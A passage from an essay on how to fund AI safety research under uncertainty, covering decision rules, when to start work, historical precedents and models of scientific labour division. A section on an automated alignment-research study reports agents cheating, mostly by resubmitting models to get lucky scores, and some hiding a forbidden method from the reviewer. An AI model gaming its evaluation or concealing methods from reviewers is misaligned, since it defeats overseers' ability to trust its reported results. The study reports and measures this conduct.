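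The model also fails when people know something about the cost of solving a problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave the example of COVID vaccines. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could supply billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. The post itself adds problems that no one has a plan for solving, such as teleportation. Another commenter reported that MIRI saw no promising way to approach the core problem of AI risk. If MIRI is right, doubling its budget might achieve very little.

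Cotton-Barratt argues that total returns across a field of many problems should also be roughly logarithmic. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost around $1 million as problems that cost around $10 million, and that the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest, the second group brings the same benefit for ten times the money. The argument fails if benefits vary too widely, for example if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, as a supporter of hits-based giving expects.

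As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, though he says other causes may have contributed. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. The difference matters here because AI safety is a young field. With square-root returns, an extra dollar adds pV/(2√x), so the best shares are proportional to the square of pV. The three problems above would then get about $6.6 million, $2.4 million and $1 million. But Wagner-Döbler counted leading researchers, whose number may be a poor measure of progress.

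### Buying information

Now suppose that strategic researchers offer to study whether A or B is real, for $1 million. The funder would have $9 million left, which gives a 45 percent chance of success on the real problem if returns are proportional. If the study names the right problem a share q of the time, following it gives a chance of 0.45q. Putting everything on A without a study gives 0.30. The study is therefore worth buying only if:

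q > 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 67 percent

A study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing to the funder, who can do as well by always betting on A. One that is right 80 percent of the time would be worth up to $2.5 million, and a perfect study up to $4 million.

The accuracy the study needs also depends on how returns change with spending. With the logarithmic returns in the table, spending $9 million on the real problem gives a 47.7 percent chance of success, while the best split without a study gives 35.4 percent. The study has to identify the real problem more than about 74 percent of the time to improve on the split, because the split already protects the funder against guessing wrong. With a $6 million threshold, any accuracy above 60 percent is enough, because the study is funded from $4 million that can't buy anything else.

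Strategic work looks much better when other people use its results. If the same $1 million study guided $100 million of spending, and returns grew in proportion to spending, it would pay for itself at any accuracy above 60.6 percent. This may be the best argument for funding strategy research from a common pool, as long as the other donors would act on the results.

Not every unknown deserves a study. Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, lists many of them in four groups:

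- **Timelines:** when AGI arrives, and how sudden or explosive progress is.
- **Development setting:** how many groups build it, whether companies or governments lead, and how openly they work.
- **Technology:** what the first AGI is based on, and how easily people can see how it works.
- **Safety work:** how much there will be, on which problems, and what is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

He suggests trying to change a variable only if people can affect it a lot, it matters a lot to the outcome, and they know which direction is better. The amount of well-directed safety work meets these conditions. He considers timelines a bad variable to try to change. They still matter to a funder who would support different work with five years left than with fifty, but studying them has no value to a funder who would make the same grants either way.

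Cotton-Barratt also gives a rule for comparing work aimed at different scenarios:

ratio of value = odds ratio × leverage ratio

Leverage is how much good the work does if its scenario comes true. In the example, B is two-thirds as likely as A, so B is the better choice if money spent on it would do more than 1.5 times as much good if B is real as money spent on A would do if A is real. If $10 million had an 80 percent chance of solving B, spending it all on B would give a 32 percent chance of success, compared with 30 percent for spending it all on A. Leverage also affects when to do the work, since people can picture near-term AI more clearly than distant AI.

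### Choosing without odds

All these calculations use the 60 and 40 percent, and people who disagree about the odds may want a rule that does without them. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is one such rule. The regret of a plan is the gap between what it achieves and what the best plan would have achieved, given what turned out to be true. The funder picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. With proportional returns, the regrets are:

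| Plan | Regret if A is real | Regret if B is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All on B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule selects the even split, although putting everything on A has a better chance of success by the funder's own estimates. It would still do so if the funder were 95 percent sure of A.

The economist Charles Manski's *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) illustrates the appeal of splitting with an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and anyone left untreated dies. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half is certain to save half. Manski thinks a health agency could reasonably choose either policy.

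The comparison with AI is imperfect because half a population can survive x-pox, while an AI catastrophe could affect everyone. Splitting safety funding evenly gives a 25 percent chance of success whichever problem is real, and the research may still fail completely. Manski sees a similar limit in climate policy, where governments can try different rules on different emitters but everyone shares the same climate.

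He also argues for splitting because people learn from it. If x-pox comes in two waves, doctors who split the treatments in the first can see which one works and give it to everyone in the second. In a more ordinary example, a school district tries a summer programme whose effect could be anything from useless to excellent. It starts with 32.5 percent of pupils and raises the share to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent as good results come in. Safety research gives less of this feedback, because if a team fails to solve problem A, the funder still doesn't know whether A was real.

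Manski also gives a formula for dividing resources between an established option of known value W and a new one whose value lies somewhere between L and U:

share for the new option = (U − W) ÷ (U − L)

Suppose the whole budget would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent if spent on an established safety programme, and by anything from 0 to 50 percent if spent on a speculative one. The formula gives 60 percent of the money to the speculative programme. If its supporters persuade the funder that it might cut the risk by 80 percent, its share rises to 75 percent. The formula therefore rewards people for making bigger claims, which is a serious weakness. Karnofsky's method of shrinking estimates penalises bigger claims when they come with bigger errors.

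Adding a problem to the list also changes how minimax regret divides the money. With three problems, each gets a third, however unlikely one of them is to matter. If one were how the *Tao Te Ching* might make AI safer, the funder would spend $3.3 million on it. According to *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of investment research by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, an equal split comes close to giving the best worst case when the funder is highly uncertain about every option, and about equally uncertain about each. Few people are that uncertain about whether the *Tao Te Ching* could make AI safer, so this condition would rarely justify giving it a third. The summary also counts doing nothing as one of the options, which deserves only an equal share, and this is a reason not to hold back all the money.

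*Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) finds that the rule recommends a split in a large class of planning problems, including nonlinear ones. But the rule can fail to settle the choice when there is a funding threshold. If research needs $6 million to have any chance, for example, every way of dividing the $10 million has the same largest regret, 0.5. The funder could reduce the expected regret to 0.25 by tossing a coin to decide which option gets all the money.

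*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a regulator's decision about how an AI laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, fixing the shares before anyone knows how safety research works does nearly as well as waiting to find out. The exception is safety work that also makes AI more capable, because it changes which divisions are feasible. Although the numbers come from a scenario rather than measurements, the result shows that even a very large unknown may not be worth much study if the best plan is nearly the same whatever the answer.

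### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with a plan and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Planners agree on their goals, the actions they could take and what they don't know. They run each plan through a computer model many times under different assumptions and find what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan to remove the weakness, often by choosing warning signs to watch for and deciding in advance how to respond.

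The funder can do this by hand. Suppose the goal is at least a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of A could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, and returns could follow any row of the earlier table. Putting everything on A misses the goal whenever the chance of A is below 40 percent. An even split misses it whenever research needs $6 million. Giving $6 million to A and $4 million to B misses it only when both are true.

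Given that weakness, it may be better for the funder to begin with small grants for both problems and agree to concentrate the rest of the money on one if the teams find they can't make progress without a much larger programme. People who disagree strongly about the odds of A might all accept this plan.

They would still have to agree on the goal. If they want a 30 percent chance of success and returns are proportional, the 6-4 split always falls short, while putting everything on A meets the goal whenever A's chance is at least 60 percent. The method gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other. It also tests a plan only against futures that somebody has thought to include, so it offers little protection if a crucial consideration is missing.

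### When nobody knows whether the work helps

The example assumes that research on the wrong problem is merely wasted, but some work might do harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when doubt about whether an action will do harm should trouble people.

Much of the uncertainty about long-run effects shouldn't affect the choice. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and so alter history for centuries. But walking past her could have the same sort of effect, and there is no reason to think a good result is more likely either way, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value calculation.

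Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real arguments on both sides and no accepted way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also affect population size for generations. People can reasonably disagree about whether that effect is good or bad, and it might matter more than the lives saved directly. Research that makes AI more obedient may be similar, if it prevents accidents but also brings forward the deployment of dangerous systems.

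She suggests representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the example, the funder might accept any chance of A between 40 and 70 percent. With proportional returns, the best plan is to put everything on A if the chance is above 50 percent and everything on B if it is below. Greaves considers several rules for what the funder may then do:

- A liberal rule forbids a plan only if some other plan is better at every probability in the set. It allows all on A, all on B and the even split.
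- A restrictive rule forbids a plan if some other plan is better at any probability in the set. It forbids everything the funder could do.
- Another rule makes it indeterminate whether a plan is allowed when the probabilities disagree.

None of these settles where the funder should send the money. Greaves also doubts that the liberal rule explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under that rule, the funder is like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two equally good piles of hay. An extra handful of hay would have settled the donkey's choice, but an extra $500,000 for A would not settle the funder's, because B would still be much better if A's chance were 40 percent.

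A sceptic would tell the funder to settle on a best guess and follow the arithmetic, and Greaves accepts that this may be right. Andreas Mogensen is more pessimistic in *Maximal Cluelessness*, where he argues that the permissive rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. He concludes that no convincing decision theory both suits people who care about the long-term future and takes full account of how little they know.

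### The numbers nobody has

Nobody can measure the chance that problem A is real. Estimates of V are just as uncertain, because they depend on how bad a catastrophe would be and on how much future people count. The shape of returns is also a guess, since no one can give the same safety problem to two identical fields with different budgets and compare the results.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) focuses on another missing number, the amount of protection a month of safety research provides. Its model gives a laboratory at most 30 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all thinking tasks, while keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed limit. Without any protection, the final system's risk would be about 57 times that limit. At the productivity Gan assumes, safety research would need at least 17.2 months of the laboratory's entire computing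 power to bring the risk within the limit. At half that productivity, it would need more than 34 months, so the laboratory would have to miss the deadline or exceed the limit. Nobody has measured this productivity, so Gan fitted it to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

The value of strategic work is even harder to estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes Max Dalton's model for comparing spending on strategy with spending on technical research. Technical projects fit the model best because they have clearer feedback. A funder who relies on such a model may favour technical work simply because its benefits are easier to quantify.

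The funder can still ask how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. If returns are proportional and no study is on offer, A should get everything whether its chance is 60 or 80 percent. The difference matters if the $1 million study is on offer, because the study would have to be 67 percent accurate to be worth funding at the lower chance and 89 percent accurate at the higher one. The funder would have very little evidence about whether strategic researchers could reach either figure. The community could also spread its bets when no single researcher can, a difference that the philosopher Philip Kitcher has modelled for science in general.

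## Starting early or waiting until the problem is clearer

A funder who asks for stronger evidence usually has to wait for it. Waiting saves money that might have gone to the wrong problem, and that money can earn interest. But if the danger arrives before the evidence does, the funder loses the chance to reduce it.

### Hanson's argument for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that broad technologies such as energy and transport improve gradually through many competing suppliers, and that people mostly deal with problems as they appear. If AI develops in the same way, it will slowly replace people in roles such as employee, supplier and soldier, and most of the harm it does will come through those roles. Competition already limits such harm, because workers can leave a bad employer and every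 army faces rival armies. AI systems may be cleverer than people, but they would face rival systems, and people would have AI advisers.

Hanson applies this to loss of control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes seize control too, and he thinks the usual defences against them are mostly good enough. Liability insurance can cover the damage where one owner's loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with a car or a plane.

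Hanson sees little point in planning how to control AI long before anyone has seen it do the tasks where losing control would matter. People have usually controlled systems by knowing the details of how those systems did their tasks, and money invested now will pay for more analysis later. Some people also fear that AI will push a fragile culture and its institutions out of a stable state. Hanson replies that any big change could do this, so people with this fear should try to slow change in general.

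Hanson allows an exception if progress is "lumpy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a few breakthroughs to produce a single system that suddenly overpowers everyone else. Early work would then be valuable, because nobody could learn from a first failure. Hanson thinks this unlikely, since sudden advances in narrow areas tend to average out across a field as wide as mental work. He doesn't mind small groups studying the possibility on small budgets, but he is puzzled by experts who reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still consider early work on control urgent. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he treated waiting as the default and asked for arguments that AI is an exception.

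Those experts could answer that people might not notice a problem even if progress is gradual. The taxi firm notices because its passengers complain, but no one would complain about a system that hid faults in its work. Competition protects people less if rival firms all use copies of the same model, since one fault could affect every firm at once, and insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

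Hanson's argument for waiting is stronger when the work is designing controls for machines nobody can yet describe. It also depends on a condition that can change: in 2022 he wrote that no current system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Four years later, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were measuring deception and power-seeking in ordinary language models, so even someone who accepts his reasoning has less reason to wait before working on those problems.

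### Which work is worth more when done early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord thought that whether to start early depends on the kind of work. He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted, with distant dangers blurred. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more, or that the AI industry would have done the research anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

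Other work gains from an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction. An early correction saves more wasted effort. Much strategic work is of this kind.
- **Self-improvement** includes training, better organisation and political influence. A person who gets a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50.
- **Growth** increases the labour available later. Money invested at a few percent a year might buy twice as much work in two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

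Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

He concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, attract academics or help with fundraising.

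After writing the essay he added a further reason for early research, which came from Cotton-Barratt and rests on a point Baumann also made, that safety work counts for more if AI arrives early. Suppose researchers will have done 100 years of work between them if dangerous AI comes early, and 1,000 years if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work is worth ten times as much in the early case. If early arrival has a 10 percent chance, then:

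value of a year's work now = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

value of a year's work after the early date = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The later work would have to be 2.1 times as well aimed to be worth as much as the earlier work. Ord thought better knowledge could easily make the later work ten times as valuable, and in that case waiting is still better.

### Physicists and the atomic bomb

Katja Grace studied two past attempts to deal with a dangerous technology, including the physicist Leo Szilard's effort to keep nuclear research secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings.

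Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic weapon, and foresaw that it could produce enormous explosions. Leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, and the historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He feared that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Grace found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

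Physicists learned of nuclear fission in early 1939, and Szilard discussed the danger with Enrico Fermi in New York. Both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. That spring, Szilard and his friends persuaded several American laboratories to hold back their results, and won support from prominent British physicists. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They thought the important facts were already leaking out, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. The team published its estimate of how many neutrons fission releases, and the publication led to official research programmes in Germany and Britain.

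Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked them not to publish, and the head of their group eventually agreed. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

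The case is better evidence for preparing early than for trying to solve the problem early. Szilard's earliest measure, the patent, achieved the least, and secrecy worked best once physicists knew which results were dangerous. But he recognised the importance of the carbon result partly because he had been thinking about chain reactions for years. He might also have won over the French if he had built more influence first. Weart thinks they would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them.

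### Biologists at Asilomar

The other case is a 1975 meeting in California about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, traces concern about this work to a 1972 plan by Paul Berg and his colleagues to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium. Berg stopped after another scientist objected. New methods soon made such experiments much easier, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of them, which scientists everywhere observed. The conference then ended the halt and drew up safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health required the researchers it funded to follow them.

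The scientists acted even though they had no standard way to estimate the risk and often called it speculative. But they could already do the experiments they feared. Grace found little sign that anyone at the meeting prepared for dangers more than fifteen years away, or that earlier research on the problem had helped them. The case therefore supports acting on weak evidence once a danger is close, which fits with much of what Hanson recommends.

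The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The rules still improved general laboratory safety, although concern about engineered organisms probably drew attention away from natural ones that would make better weapons. Grace couldn't tell whether the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Biologists could also stop their experiments while they thought, which AI researchers may not be able to do.

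Two cases are too few to show how often early action works. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six similar cases, including these two. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats such a shortage of cases as a reason for pessimism about AI safety if people have often tried to prevent novel dangers long in advance and failed, but not if they have rarely tried.

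### When AI does the research

Ord and Hanson mostly compared human work now with human work later. A funder can now also wait for AI systems to do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well current systems do such research on ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

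For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small language model, and saw one another's results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, whose questions the agents never saw. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

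share = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method fails to improve the result on even one test. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

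Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

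Monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating, but the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What to leave for later

These results give some support to leaving well-defined problems to AI. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If later systems are better or cheaper, a funder who waits will get more research for the same money. This extends Ord's point that the work may be easier with tools that don't exist yet.

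The savings depend on being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, and they don't claim the results apply to open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research is full of tasks that people can't judge reliably. Training AI on human approval won't solve this, since people may approve wrong answers. If AIs doing this research repeatedly make the same undetected mistake, developers could deploy a dangerous system because the research appears to show it is safe.

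Work on checking AI research therefore can't wait until AI does most of the research. Someone also has to find new faults and build tests for them, because the agents need a test to improve against. They need more than one, since their improvement on a single test didn't carry over to others.

The team with the scheming detector could leave much of the fine-tuning to AI, but it should start now on collecting varied examples of deception and finding out what the detector misses. Agreements between rival developers also need an early start if they depend on trust, as Szilard discovered. So do problems that people must solve before AI systems become capable researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also prioritize these problems.

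### If powerful AI comes soon

Short timelines weaken Hanson's financial argument, because savings growing at 3 percent a year gain only 16 percent in five years. His argument about control could still hold, because AI could arrive soon and still improve gradually enough for warning signs to appear, though people would have less time to respond to each one.

They also reverse much of Ord's advice. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away, which left time to train people and build a movement. The DeepMind team now considers AGI plausible by 2030. In the earlier example, direct research done now is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above about 47 percent, even if later work would be ten times as well targeted. Quick strategic work can still be worthwhile if it redirects that research, but a ten-year programme to develop strategists probably isn't.

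Short timelines favour only some technical work. A theory that needs a long series of discoveries may not be ready in time unless AI speeds it up. AI systems that can do research would also arrive sooner, but people might have only a short time to use them before they became dangerous. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each experiment on those faults would take much longer than their 30-minute training runs. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, even with AI doing the research.

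## Why a scientific field might need speculative programmes

A slow theoretical programme looks like a poor investment to a funder who expects AGI within a few years. But if every funder turns such programmes down, nobody will be working on the neglected ideas when the popular ones fail.

In a healthy field, researchers test their ideas, correct their errors, find new problems and drop programmes that have failed. Researchers can do some of these well and others badly. After Herb Terrace exposed the errors in the work with the chimpanzee Nim, many funders withdrew from ape language research, which made it harder to pursue any good questions that remained. Researchers can also publish for decades without testing an assumption they all share.

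### Tradition and innovation

In a 1959 lecture, "The Essential Tension", the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that science needs both tradition and innovation, although the two conflict. Most scientists do what he later called normal science, which means solving puzzles within a framework they rarely question. Kuhn thought this helps them make discoveries. Someone who knows exactly what an experiment should show will notice when it shows something else, and if skilled scientists fail for years to solve a puzzle, they have good reason to doubt the framework.

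Some scientists also have to try a new framework before the evidence for it is strong. Kuhn later explained that reasonable scientists can differ over when to do this because they share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently. Some therefore take up a new theory early while others keep defending the old one. If they all weighed these values by the same formula, they would all switch at the same time, and nobody would have done the early work that made the new theory worth choosing.

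Kuhn's argument for working within a tradition applies less clearly to AI safety, where researchers still disagree about basic questions such as whether advanced AI will be a single agent.

### When to give up on a programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell a struggling research programme from a failing one. He argued that a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters protect, and other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the event.

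Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, with opposite results. They did it first when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They did it again to explain the orbit of Mercury, but nobody found the planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity.

A funder could apply this test to the scheming detector. Suppose the detector fails on a new family of models, and the team revises its theory to explain why. The revision is progressive if it also predicts which other models will escape detection and experiments confirm the prediction. If the team has to revise the theory after every failure and the revisions predict nothing new, its programme is degenerating.

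A degenerating programme can recover, which makes Lakatos's standard hard to apply. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard gives no practical advice without a time limit, because a supporter can always ask to wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record, but added that journals may reject their papers and foundations may refuse them money. He therefore left the decision to funders without telling them when to make it.

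### Why some people should work on the less likely idea

Whether to continue a programme also depends on how many people are already working on its rivals. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. Everyone uses X-rays because everyone agrees they are more promising, and the community has still not found the structure.

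In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

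Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2 for both methods, and p is 50 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for model building.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 14 | 6 | 68% |
| 11 | 9 | 70% |

If all 20 chemists use X-rays, the last to join adds only 0.2 percentage points to the community's chance of success, but would add 5.4 points by building models instead. Nine of them should therefore build models, even though all 20 think X-rays are more likely to work.

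A small community, however, may do better if everyone uses the same method. With the same figures, three chemists should all use X-rays, because the third would add 6.1 percentage points that way and only 5.4 by building models instead. Concentrating also makes sense when a method needs almost the whole workforce before it makes progress.

Kitcher then asks how a community could reach a good division without anyone in charge. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method gives each chemist a smaller chance of the prize, so some leave it. In the example they settle at 14 and 6, and these selfish chemists do much better than the ones who all chose the most promising method.

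Competition works less well if a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may solve this problem. A funder could do the same by paying for a complete team rather than one fellowship.

The model also assumes that the community can recognise a correct answer when someone finds it, but alignment researchers often can't. If a method can win praise now and fail later on a more capable system, competition for credit may draw people towards whatever impresses reviewers.

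Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better than everyone abandoning it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence he had.

### Disagreement that lasts long enough

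Kitcher's chemists know the odds of success from the start. The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to learn the odds and may stop too soon.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his first model with doctors who are choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50 percent of the time, and everyone knows this. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. Each round has three steps:

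1. Every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that the doctor currently thinks is better.
2. The doctors share their results with the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If all the doctors come to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one and they learn nothing more about it. Bad luck can easily cause this. In about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 patients, the new drug will help fewer than 500, even though it is the better drug.

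When every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can make them all stop testing the better drug at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from the doctors on either side, some won't see the bad results and will keep testing. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree but agreed on the better drug more often. In a 2010 paper he found that strong initial opinions could have a similar effect, because stubborn doctors kept testing after a disappointing result.

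He called the useful kind of disagreement transient diversity. It lasts long enough to give each option a fair test and then ends. When he put very stubborn doctors in a ring, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) similarly warns that mechanisms that create diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

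Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the model with many other numbers and found that the ring helps only when learning is hard. With ten doctors, its advantage is less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51 percent of the time, and disappears if the drug works 52.5 percent of the time. The ring also helps less in a larger community. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected community chose correctly in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring always chose correctly but took 1,977.

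AI safety may well be a hard case, with few researchers and little data on many questions. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. They prefer to have some researchers keep testing the less popular theory, or to demand more data before anyone settles the question. Transient diversity was needed in all the models they discuss, but poor communication helped in only some of them.

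Researchers can accept the majority's opinion and still test the alternative, so they don't have to be stubborn. In *The mix matters*, researchers who move their opinions towards those of colleagues who disagree harm inquiry only when they also work on whichever hypothesis they now think most likely to be true.

Zollman's historical example was the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuited to detecting the bacteria that cause ulcers. By the usual account, other researchers trusted his large study and gave up on a bacterial cause, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified one in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

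Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, 2021) analysed the English-language research from the ten years before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce their results. Doctors also had treatments that reduced stomach acid, including an operation that seemed to work. Ulcer research is therefore a poor example of researchers communicating too much, and Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann doubt that historians will easily find a better one, but the correct hypothesis still had almost no support for decades.

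### Explorers and followers

Zollman's doctors choose between two known options, but a young field may not know what its options are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 possible approaches. The height of each square represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most squares are worthless, and the rest form two hills.

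Their scientists start on flat ground and follow one of three rules. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, "mavericks" avoid them, and "controls" ignore what others have done. Groups of ten followers never found both peaks, while groups of ten mavericks found both in 99 percent of runs. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches the community explored from 17 to 28 percent, partly because the mavericks opened paths for the followers. Weisberg and Muldoon expected mavericks to cost more, so they recommended mixing a few of them with many followers.

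Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, checked the original computer code and found mistakes in two of the three rules. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time when the published rule told them to keep walking. Alexander and his co-authors then tried two simpler rules that also ignore other scientists:

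| Rule followed by ten scientists | Runs that found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |
| Walk at random, then climb any hill | 98.9% | 249 |
| Walk in a straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Controls, as programmed | 95% | 6,075 |

Mavericks still find the peaks fastest, but much of their apparent advantage came from being compared with scientists who barely moved. The random walkers were also helped by being able to sense which way was uphill. Alexander and colleagues also studied more rugged landscapes and found that dividing labour helps there only in particular circumstances. Scientists may be unable to tell whether those circumstances apply to them.

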